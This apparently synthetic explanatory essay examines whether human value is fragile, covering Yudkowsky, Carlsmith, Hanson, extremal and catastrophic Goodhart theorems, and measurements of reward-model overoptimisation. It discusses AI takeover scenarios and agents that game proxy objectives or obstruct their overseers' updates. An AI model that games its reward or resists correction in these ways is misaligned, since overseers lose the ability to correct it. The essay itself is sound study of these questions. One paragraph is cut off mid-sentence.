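# Is human value fragile, and would powerful people create terrible futures?

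## The two questions and how they are connected

Value fragility is the thesis that if a very powerful agent pursued goals close to human values but not the same, the resulting future would be worth very little by human standards. The idea comes from discussions of artificial intelligence, where it underlies much of the worry about building machines more capable than people. It also raises a question about people, because if a small difference in values is enough to ruin a future, then a future controlled by one person or a few might be ruined for everyone whose values differ from theirs.

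Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, set out the thesis in 2009 in the essay *Value is Fragile*, which now belongs to the online collection Read the Sequences. He claimed that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals, and the word matters, because Yudkowsky was not asking for a future that preserves the opinions of 2009. A galaxy of strange beings, trading goods that no human could imagine and living lives that no human could follow, was his picture of success. What he expected if the inheritance broke was something dull, a universe "tiled with paperclips". (The paperclip maximiser, a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can and cares about nothing else, is the field's stock example.)

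Yudkowsky's reason was that valuable things come about only because some agent values them and acts to create them. His claim goes further than the complexity of value, which holds that what humans care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. A complicated thing may survive the loss of a part, but Yudkowsky held that losing just one of certain parts of human value, such as the dislike of endless repetition, would leave the future worthless. He added that this is not true of every part. He admitted that the essay states a conclusion more than it argues for one, and wrote that the full defence was spread over three quarters of his earlier blog posts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) still describes the fragility of human value as an assumption on which a core argument for the danger of AI relies.

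### Values, optimisation and reflection

In this literature, an agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake. A utility function (or value function) represents these values by giving every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Hardly anyone thinks that people have such a function in their heads. People's wishes conflict, and it is unclear what it would mean to pursue contradictory values as far as possible. Philosophers therefore often speak of "values on reflection", meaning what an agent would endorse after learning more and thinking longer under conditions it accepts. This notion is contested because different conditions might lead the same person to different conclusions.

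Optimisation is the process of pushing the world towards states that score highly. Cross and colleagues define it as a shift of probability. Before the agent acts, each state $x$ has some probability $p(x)$. The agent has a value function $g$ and an amount of optimising power $k$, and in one simple version its efforts change the probability of $x$ to

$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

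Suppose there are only two possible futures, equally likely at the start, and the agent values them at 0.9 and 0.7. With $k=1$, the future it prefers becomes 55% likely. With $k=10$ it becomes 88% likely, and with $k=50$ more than 99.99% likely. The agent's preference is mild and does not change, but enough power makes the preferred future nearly certain.

But power alone does not make value fragile. A second agent that ranked these two futures the other way round would get 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is no disaster. Value is fragile only if, among the enormous number of futures an advanced civilisation could bring about, the one at the top of one agent's ranking tends to lie near the bottom of another's. The thesis is therefore about extreme optimisation, which is powerful enough to reach outcomes far outside ordinary experience. The agent usually imagined doing this is a superintelligence,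 which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* as an AI whose intelligence far exceeds our own in every area.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, pulled apart three claims that people tend to treat as one.

- **Value fragility.** If two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimised very intensely for the values of one will by default be quite low in value for the other.
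- **Non-convergent reflection.** If two agents start with slightly different desires and convictions, the values they would endorse on reflection will differ at least somewhat.
- **Real-world divergence.** If two agents start with slightly different desires and convictions, a future optimised very intensely for what one of them would endorse on reflection will by default be quite low in value by the reflective standards of the other.

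Either of the first two claims could be true while the other is false. Together they imply the third, which is the one with consequences for actual people, since any two people differ at least slightly.

Suppose Ines thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good from the inside, while Paul thinks that understanding and achievement matter too. Both want less disease and less poverty today. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) observes that the main theories of wellbeing give fairly similar advice at present, because money, education and health are useful on all of them. With mature technology, the advice could differ much more. Ines's best future might consist of minds designed for continuous bliss that never learn or accomplish anything, and Paul would score that future close to zero.

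Suppose the two futures do compare this way, so that value is fragile. Suppose also that reflection converges, meaning that with enough time and argument, Ines would come to agree with Paul, or he with her. Their disagreement would then be temporary. They would still have to fear haste, because anyone who acts on today's opinions before the thinking is done could build the wrong future and make it permanent.

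Suppose instead that Ines and Paul could reflect for a thousand years and never agree, but that the most intense pleasures a mind can have turn out to come from real discovery and hard-won achievement. Ines, who wants only pleasure, then fills the future with discoveries. Paul values that future nearly as highly as the one he would have made himself. His own best future suits Ines too, because it is full of people delighted by what they have done. Neither loses much, even though they never agree. Whether value is fragile between two people therefore depends on what is feasible and how many resources it takes, as well as on their values.

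Fragility can also fail for other reasons. Carlsmith notes that someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip would get their wish from a paperclip maximiser. More usefully, he thinks a little niceness can make a large difference. If Ines cares even somewhat about how things go by Paul's values, and she can satisfy most of her own wishes with part of the available resources, she has reason to set some of the rest aside for him. Carlsmith does not claim to know whether value fragility is true. He thinks the terms are too imprecise for a clear answer and asks for more rigorous work on when it should hold.

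He was also unsure how extreme the optimisation has to be. Even a half-hearted paperclip maximiser would make little that humans want, but its goal is far from human values. When values are as close as those of Ines and Paul, pursuing them moderately tends to produce similar behaviour, and according to Carlsmith it takes more extreme pursuit to make the behaviour diverge.

### From machines to people

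None of the three claims mentions machines. Yudkowsky's sentence makes inheritance from human morals a necessary condition for a good future, but it does not follow that a future built on any particular human's morals would be good. The usual theoretical argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, the failure in which a proxy tracks the true goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Carlsmith has pointed out that this argument could apply just as well between one human and another. Humans share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, so two humans presumably differ less than a human and a machine do, but nobody has shown how small a difference must be to be harmless.

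People with different values have lived alongside each other for a long time without this problem arising in its full form. This is surely partly because no one has been able to optimise the world alone. Rivals, laws and the need for other people's cooperation have limited the power differential, which is the gap between what one actor can do to others and what they can do to resist. Advanced AI might remove that limit, even if engineers succeed in making it obedient. An obedient AI does what its controller intends and has no moral aims of its own that override this. If it were also superintelligent, its controller would in effect have its optimising power. So even a complete solution to the problem of machines with the wrong goals would leave open the question of what one person, or a few, would do with overwhelming power.

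Answering the first question does not settle the second. A ruler who means well can still produce a bad future by getting human values slightly wrong, and fragility matters a great deal in this case because it determines how bad the result of a small error would be. But a ruler can also produce a bad future by acting out of self-interest, ideology or cruelty, without trying to do good, and proof that value is robust would then offer little reassurance.

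A well-meaning ruler could still hit a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. If value is fragile, a great deal depends on what the people in control are trying to do and how well they understand it. These are questions about human beings that the mathematics of optimisation cannot answer.

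### Two standards for a good future

A future might count as good because those who live in it are happy, free, safe and glad to be alive, or because it comes close to the best that was achievable. It could easily meet the first standard and still fall far short of the second.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the second standard precisely, using a scale on which extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A "best feasible" future is what humanity would achieve if things went at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. They use gambles to define the scores in between. For example, a future scores 0.3 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future is one that scores at least 0.5.

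Their test case is what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that harms no one else. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. By the first standard, this future seems hard to improve. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such futures would be wonderful in absolute terms, but argue that they may still fall short of 0.5, for example because they are so small compared with what a civilisation could build across many galaxies.

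Anyone who gives common-sense utopia a value below 0.5 is committed to preferring a coin toss between a best feasible future and the end of humanity over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would immediately refuse that bet, and Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that the view behind it is not intuitively obvious. People who refuse it hold an easygoing view, at least about this case, on which many futures come close in value to the best feasible one, while people who would take it hold a fussier view.

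People's contentment with their future doesn't establish that it is a good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it being discontented, and that people might even engineer their preferences to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. *Visualizing Utopia*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes an extreme case in which everyone feels maximum pleasure at all times. Many people regard such a future as a dystopia.

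Many disputes about fragility come from mixing the two standards. If one person claims that the rule of an ordinary, decent human would lose 99.99% of the value of the future, and another replies that the people living under that rule would be fine, they may both be right. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* worried that such fractions are misleading, because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren, yet our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher. Yudkowsky, however, meant something close to barren. He wrote of a future whose loss one would not mourn. That is a far stronger claim than that the future falls short of an astronomically high maximum, and evidence for the weaker claim is not yet evidence for his.

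### Disappointing, empty and terrible futures

A future can fall short of the best by being disappointing, empty or terrible. A disappointing future contains real value but much less than it could have, and scores above 0 but below 0.5 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. An empty future, like the universe of paperclips, contains almost nothing that matters either way and scores about 0. A terrible future contains so much suffering that extinction would have been better, so its score is negative. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, used finer categories in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*. His top category, strong utopia, requires at least 95% of the future's potential value, and he separated mediocre outcomes from dystopias.

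People disagree about how to rank these outcomes. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering would find an empty universe close to acceptable, and Carlsmith observes that the worry about fragility seems largely not to apply to such values. Most goals, pursued to the limit, would not fill the universe with misery. On most other views, an empty universe is a catastrophe, though not the worst one.

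The distinction also matters when comparing machines with people. Yudkowsky expected an empty future because good things do not appear unless some agent wants them, and much the same is true of suffering on a vast scale. A paperclip maximiser has no use for either, though its work might cause suffering as a by-product. So much of what humans want involves other minds that an empty future is less likely under a human ruler. A ruler who cares about other people might produce a future that is merely disappointing, or one that is much better than that. But some people want submission or revenge, which require conscious victims.

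## Thought experiments that remove one value

Yudkowsky used three thought experiments, all from the 2009 essay in Read the Sequences, to illustrate the danger of losing a single value. In each, a mind holds nearly all human values but lacks one, and it has enough power to do as it likes with all the space and time it can reach. The reader has to judge the future that follows.

### The three minds

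The first mind lacks boredom, by which Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time. The mind does not suffer, and by its own standards every replay is as good as the first. Judging this future worthless depends on the intuition that the millionth identical copy of a wonderful hour adds little or nothing to the first. Many people share this intuition, but it isn't rationally required. Someone who thinks pleasure counts in full wherever and whenever it occurs would get an enormous total from the replays and might rank this future close to the best.

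It is also unclear how much of human value Yudkowsky has removed. A mind with almost all human values presumably wants to learn and discover things, and it could not do that by replaying one discovery, because nobody discovers the same thing twice. Its other values would then bring some variety, and the future would be less bleak than he says. A defender could reply that wanting a discovery to be new is part of what Yudkowsky means by boredom. If so, he has removed much more than a dislike of repetition.

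The second mind knows which feelings humans enjoy most, but not that those feelings ought to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether people would plug themselves into a device that could give them any experience they liked. This future is dull too, because the mind feels constant novelty while nothing new happens. The intuition is that love and achievement are worth more than the feelings that go with them, and that it matters whether our beliefs about our own lives are true.

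This verdict is the most disputed of the three. Ines, who values only pleasure, would call the second mind's future a success. Some people hold her view after careful thought, so a human ruler could create this future on purpose, without any machine misunderstanding its instructions.

The third mind is the reverse of the second. It values everything humans value except subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still partly confused him. The intuition here is that a future has value only if it contains someone for whom things can go well. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares contrasts an empty art gallery with one that has someone in it to appreciate the art. Hedonists and their critics can agree on this verdict, although someone who values beauty whether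 or not anyone sees it might still find something to admire. Few human rulers would be indifferent to consciousness, but a ruler could fill the future with machines that only act as if they feel, in the mistaken belief that they do feel.

Yudkowsky's claim covers only some values. He did not say which losses would be harmless, but candidates are easy to think of. Soares, for example, prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and he says this is not the kind of preference he worries about machines failing to share.

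### Why other minds need not get bored

Many people's first response to the three minds is that a superintelligence would be smart enough to notice that replaying one experience forever is pointless, and would change its goals. Yudkowsky's answer draws on an account of where human values came from.

Ancestors who enjoyed sweet food and sex left more descendants, so natural selection produced creatures that enjoy these things rather than creatures that calculate how to have the most descendants. People today also like artificial sweeteners and use contraception, neither of which helps spread their genes. The enjoyment began as an instrumental value, useful because it led to something else, and became a terminal value, which people hold for its own sake.

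*Complexity of value*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, uses this history to explain why human values are complex. Different pressures produced different drives, and there is no reason to expect all of them to reduce to one. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. In technical terms, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that the shortest computer program that specifies them would be long. The entry also grants that one could coherently hold that only a small, manageable set of these values matters morally.

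Boredom was Yudkowsky's main example. Any agent that does not know its best option in advance must divide its time between trying new things (exploring) and repeating the best thing it has found (exploiting). A simple calculation suggests that not every intelligent agent would need something like boredom to do this.

Suppose a machine has $T$ days and a limitless supply of activities. It learns how good an activity is only by spending a day on it, and the scores range evenly between 0 and 1. If the machine tries $n$ activities and repeats the best of them on all the remaining days, its expected total is

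$$\frac{n}{2} + (T-n)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first term uses the average score of an untested activity, which is one half, and the second uses the average score of the best of $n$ activities, which is $n/(n+1)$. The total is highest when $n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2T}$. With a thousand days, the machine should spend about 44 of them on new things, and with a million days, about 1,400. A machine with a longer future therefore has a more monotonous life, because the share of its days spent on new things falls from 4.4% to 0.14%.

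Yudkowsky wrote that most possible maximisers would engage in "just so much efficient exploration" and then exploit what they had found. But humans want a steady stream of novelty, according to MinibearRex's (2013) LessWrong summary of *In Praise of Boredom*, a separate essay by Yudkowsky. They would not be content to keep replaying the best level of a video game, only occasionally testing another level as a possible replacement.

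Research on boredom gives this story some support. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and that the drive to seek information may have acquired a value of its own, independent of immediate reward. That is very close to Yudkowsky's account. But every adaptive organism faces this trade-off, so boredom looks less like an accident of human history, and other evolved minds might also have it. The calculation above also assumes that the world doesn't change. If activities got better and worse over the years, the machine would have to keep exploring. Yudkowsky's conclusion fits a mind that has nearly finished learning about a stable world. A superintelligence might eventually be in that position, but younger and less capable minds would not be.

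The evolutionary argument answers the original objection. A paperclip maximiser could understand that humans find its goal pointless and still pursue it, because that fact would not motivate it to stop. According to the LessWrong wiki, people and such a machine do not disagree about what is moral or about which action produces the most paperclips.

What the argument cannot establish is that any particular machine will lack human values. It concerns the whole range of possible minds, and an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing is not a random pick from that range. (Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has made a similar point with machine-generated faces, which look right even though nobody wrote down the rules for a face.)

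### Deleting a value and getting it slightly wrong

The fragility thesis is about values that differ slightly from human ones, but each mind in Yudkowsky's thought experiments lacks one value entirely. Suppose that novelty, contact with reality and consciousness are each scored from 0 to 1, and that a future's value is the product of the three scores. A zero on any of them makes the product zero, as in the thought experiments, but a future that scores 0.95 for novelty and 1 for the others loses only 5% of its value. Someone could therefore accept all of Yudkowsky's verdicts and still think that getting a value slightly wrong would do little harm.

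A small error in how strongly a mind holds a value can do much less damage than a small error in how it defines that value. A mind that dislikes repetition only nine-tenths as much as people do might reread its favourite novel every nine years instead of every ten, and little would be lost. But a mind that dislikes repetition as much as people do, and counts a video game level as new whenever the pixels change shade, could play one level for ever in slightly different colours, which would be nearly as bad as removing its capacity for boredom entirely.

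Whether that second error is small depends on how we measure it. It is tiny if we measure how much of the definition is wrong, perhaps a clause about what counts as "the same", but huge if we measure how often this mind and a human would disagree about whether something was new. The phrase "slightly different values" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a measure, and value looks much more fragile on the first measure than on the second.

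Giving a value the wrong weight can also do serious harm when an agent pursues its goals to an extreme. If two goals compete for the same resources, and each extra unit adds as much to a goal as the last one did, then a small change in the weights can shift all the resources to one goal. Mathematical models of incomplete goals give formal conditions for losses of this general kind.

The second thought experiment suggests an informal rule that leaving out a value does damage when the remaining values can be satisfied more easily without it. People who want to feel loved usually have to find someone who loves them, but a mind that can produce the feeling directly doesn't have to. When there is no easier way to satisfy the remaining values, the omission may not matter. A ruler who cared nothing for health but wanted people to live long and active lives would still have to keep them healthy.

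The best-known analogy for fragility, which appears on the LessWrong wiki, is dialling a telephone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to a person who is 90% similar to your friend, because telephone companies assign numbers without regard to who resembles whom. In many other kinds of instructions, a small error does less damage. A letter with the wrong house number still reaches the right street, and a cake with slightly too much sugar is still a cake, although one made with salt instead of sugar is inedible.

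Human values probably resemble the recipe more than the telephone number. Every digit of a telephone number is critical, but Yudkowsky thinks only some values are, so the analogy overstates his thesis. People also already differ in many of their values, and they can usually still see that a stranger's life is worth living. A defender of fragility can fairly object that ordinary life doesn't test the thesis, since nobody in it has a superintelligence's power. But this objection relies on a claim about what extreme optimisation would do, and the telephone analogy gives no evidence about that.

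Someone who reaches a wrong number can also hang up and dial again. Yudkowsky thinks a lost value could not be recovered, "for there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This is a separate claim about power. It may well hold for a machine that has already taken over the world, but not while people who still have the missing value can notice and correct the mistake.

### Would our own descendants fail the same test?

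The economist Robin Hanson wrote a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, the book makes two core arguments. The first is that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind doesn't help much in predicting what it will want in new circumstances, so nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. The second is that happy or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare, so a given selection or training process is unlikely to produce them.

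Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that these arguments "prove way too much" because they don't apply only to machines. Human descendants will also change, through culture and natural selection, in ways nobody can predict. If unpredictable change leads to joyless killers, then we should expect our great-grandchildren to be joyless killers, and we should presumably try to prevent them from existing.

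Some people told Hanson that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. He answered that values passed on by culture should change quickly too, and that he was not sure why clock time should matter rather than the number of events the creatures live through. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson thought this difference was much smaller than they claimed, because he believed culture makes people quite pliable.

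Hanson then listed three strong claims that he thinks one can reasonably doubt:

- that subjective joy and happiness are very rare (to him they seem likely to be common);
- that one can predict nothing at all from a mind's earlier selection or training;
- that all influence must happen early and is lost afterwards (there might instead be a long period in which people react to varying behaviour and reward it).

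The doubt about joy directly challenges Yudkowsky's claim that the future would be empty, but Hanson gives no argument for it. The only minds anyone has studied evolved on one planet, so his impression that joy is common and the opposing impression that it is rare are both guesses. Even if Hanson is right, Yudkowsky could reply that the second mind he imagines is full of joy and its future is still worthless. Most people would probably disagree, because even if a universe with a great deal of real happiness disappointed them, they would mourn its loss.

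Hanson argues against a slightly stronger claim about prediction than some of the passages he quotes make. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what an AI ends up wanting, which leaves room for a complicated and partly predictable one. Elsewhere, though, they call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". Experiments on trained systems can provide some evidence on this dispute, but it is hard to see what experiment would tell us how common joy is. Hanson's doubt about early influence concerns whether we could try again after a mistake, and this is where he and Yudkowsky disagree most about how the future will unfold.

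An unsigned comment below *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* uses car engines to give the defenders' answer. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it. But an engineer who knows what the engine is for can change the design and keep it working. Similarly, the commenter argues, valuable things can last into the far future if beings who love fun set out to make other beings who love fun.

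This shows that one can believe value is fragile without believing that all change is fatal, but it may not distinguish our descendants from machines. Much cultural change happens without anyone steering it, which should be dangerous by the comment's own reasoning. AI developers do try to steer their systems, by choosing what they learn from and which behaviour to reward. So the defenders must also assume that parents and teachers pass on their values much more reliably than AI developers do. This is plausible because shared genes make a child's brain much like its parents'. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way and treat culture as minor compared with DNA.

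### The reply to the cosmopolitan

Other critics think it is parochial to want the future to share our values, and would welcome a galaxy of beings who find meaning in things that mean nothing to us. Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had once believed this himself, replied in 2009 that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value and, like any other, needs someone to act on it. He added that getting rid of human standards would not lead to higher ones, because judging a change to be an improvement also requires a standard, and ours exist only in our brains.

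Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmopolitan value*, presented the dispute as a disagreement about facts. He and the cosmopolitan would welcome the same strange civilisations, but they disagree about what a paperclip maximiser would do with the universe. He thinks a cosmopolitan who really understood the result would be as horrified as he is. Soares makes the same point with ice cream. When he says that AI must share human values, people hear him demanding that it like vanilla. He wants it to share the wish for everyone, aliens included, to have whatever they enjoy, and he does not believe that minds acquire this wish automatically. Soares observes that people may hope an ant queen gets what she wants, but their hope does not make her wish the same for them.

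As a reply to someone who thinks that any future would be fine, this seems right to me​

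## Mathematical models of pursuing an incomplete goal

Several researchers have tried to determine mathematically whether an agent with a slightly wrong goal would create a worthless future. Imagining a future without novelty or consciousness may persuade someone that it would be worthless, but doesn't show that such an agent would create it. The researchers start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

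### How extremal Goodhart works

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with a list of four ways that measures can fail. The fragility thesis depends on one of these, extremal Goodhart.

Carlsmith explains the argument informally. Suppose an agent pursues a proxy objective that differs a little from the true goal. Among familiar options the two rise and fall together, which is why the proxy seemed acceptable. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger space of options, where the two may be unrelated. If so, we should expect the option with the highest proxy score to be about as good, by the true goal, as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of all the matter within reach would be worth almost nothing to anybody.

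*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful proxy can go wrong. A system can give any of three answers to a question. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a score for something irrelevant.

| Answer | Share of ordinary output | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
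| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

An answer drawn at random has an average quality of 0.74. If the system draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84, because the proxy correctly ranks A above B, and C rarely turns up. With twenty draws the average falls to 0.73, and with a hundred it falls to 0.47. An unlimited search always ends with C, the worst answer.

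The example works because the rare answer, C, is bad by assumption. If C were excellent, more searching would help. For much the same reason, Carlsmith accepts that the general argument is not conclusive, since its defenders still have to explain when and why the proxy diverges from the true goal.

### What happens to goods that a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave one such explanation, that different goods compete for the same resources. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a proxy that mentions only $J < L$ of them. The possible states of the world are limited, so beyond some point the robot can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step to score higher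 on the proxy, and never stops trying.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the floor is not tolerable. Suppose that, for every level of true utility $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ is compact. Here this means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, the robot eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor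 of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot could pursue without this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when utility and costs add up across attributes and each attribute has strongly diminishing returns. The robot keeps increasing the attributes in its proxy long after further increases have stopped mattering much to the person, and it does so by reducing other attributes, which matter more as they become scarce. They illustrate this with a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens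 with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

How much the person loses depends on how the goods combine. Suppose there are ten units of resources to divide between goods $a$ and $b$, and the best division is five each. A machine whose proxy counts only $a$ will move from $(5, 5)$ to $(10, 0)$. If true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, it falls from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29%. If true value is $\sqrt{ab}$, it falls from 5 to 0. Money and leisure might be like the first case, since a life with only one of them still has something in it. Happiness and the existence of someone to feel it are like the second. (A future whose value is the product of many such factors would be more fragile still.)

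Neither version produces the theorem's unlimited losses, because $b$ cannot fall below zero. But suppose $b$ is the welfare of a workforce, which can become negative, and that making the workers miserable frees resources for $a$. Let true value be $\sqrt{a}+b$, and let $b$ fall as far as $-90$. The machine then chooses $(100, -90)$, and true value drops from 7.24 to $-80$. Lowering the floor on $b$ further would reduce true value without limit. The future can therefore be terrible, and not just disappointing or empty, when the machine's goal omits a good that can turn into suffering rather than only disappear.

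The next table shows what happens when the machine cares about both goods but gives $b$ too little weight.

| What the machine maximises | Division chosen | True value if $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ | True value if $\sqrt{ab}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| $\sqrt{a}+0.5\sqrt{b}$ | (8, 2) | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| $a+0.9b$ | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 0 |

Halving the weight on $b$ does modest damage if the machine's own goal has diminishing returns, but without them, cutting the weight by just a tenth is as bad as leaving $b$ out. So a ruler who undervalues something but still cares a lot about the first units of it is much less dangerous than this kind of theorem might suggest.

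Small errors can still do great harm in other ways. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a highly rewarded goal. After each visit to the goal, the agent must wait a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent's best policy is to stay there forever, because the small steady reward averages more than the large rare one. Similarly, a person may keep saving money for a retirement they never take. Power is useful for almost any purpose, and a ruler who came to value it slightly for its own sake might keep it and never pursue the original purpose.

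### Three remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some changes to the model prevent the loss. One is to forbid the robot to alter anything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the world starts at $(3, 3)$, with four of the ten units unused, and true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. An unrestricted robot goes to $(10, 0)$ and lowers true value from 3.46 to 3.16. A robot that must leave $b$ alone goes to $(7, 3)$ and raises it to 4.38. But people would have to protect a large set of attributes that they haven't managed to list.

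Another remedy lets the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot will destroy any amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain elsewhere, in which case the only safe response is to turn it off at once. The proof therefore assumes an efficient robot, which takes resources from omitted goods only to spend them on the goods in its proxy. If the proxy always contains the goods that currently matter most to the person per unit of resources, small steps are sure to make the person better off. The person has to update the proxy before the robot goes too far, so the robot must not obstruct the update or change the world faster than people can react.

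Combining the two methods gives the strongest result. In each round, the robot trades off the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, leaves all the others unchanged, and then waits for new instructions. Under some further assumptions about the shapes of utility and cost, the world converges to the best possible state.

Someone who still has the complete set of values must be able to intervene in every round. A designer correcting a robot might be able to do this, but the subjects of a ruler with overwhelming power could not, unless the ruler chose to let them object or some institution could make him listen.

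### When errors in the goal are random

A goal can also be wrong because it is noisy. Suppose an agent scores each option by $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an error independent of $V$, and chooses only among options with very high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur.

An error is light-tailed if extreme values are very rare, as they are with the bell curve. If $V$ and $X$ both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. Half of the apparent gain is error, but choosing options with higher scores still raises expected true value. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the error is independent of true value and has light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting hard enough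 on the proxy makes expected true value as large as you like.

With heavy-tailed errors, extreme values are much more common. Imagine a school where the clerk occasionally types an extra zero at the end of an exam mark. The students with the very highest marks will all be beneficiaries of typing errors, and they will be of average ability. In the same way, if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, then

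$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

Selecting extremely hard on the proxy gives no more true value than not selecting at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Whether the proxy's error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one example, true value follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet almost all the highest-scoring options are mediocre ones that the noise overrates, and as selection gets stronger, the expected value of the chosen option tends to zero, the average of all the options.

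The theorem predicts a return to the average, so whether the result is "catastrophic" depends on which options are being averaged. For a chatbot, the average is an ordinary answer from the system before the extra training, so the extra training was wasted. If the options are all possible arrangements of a galaxy, the average is a wasteland, and everything is lost.

### Measurements on reward models

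Researchers have measured some of these effects in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this optimisation goes on for too long. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

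The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curve, they measured how far the system had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that when the system generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

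$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and when reinforcement learning adjusts the system itself, it follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

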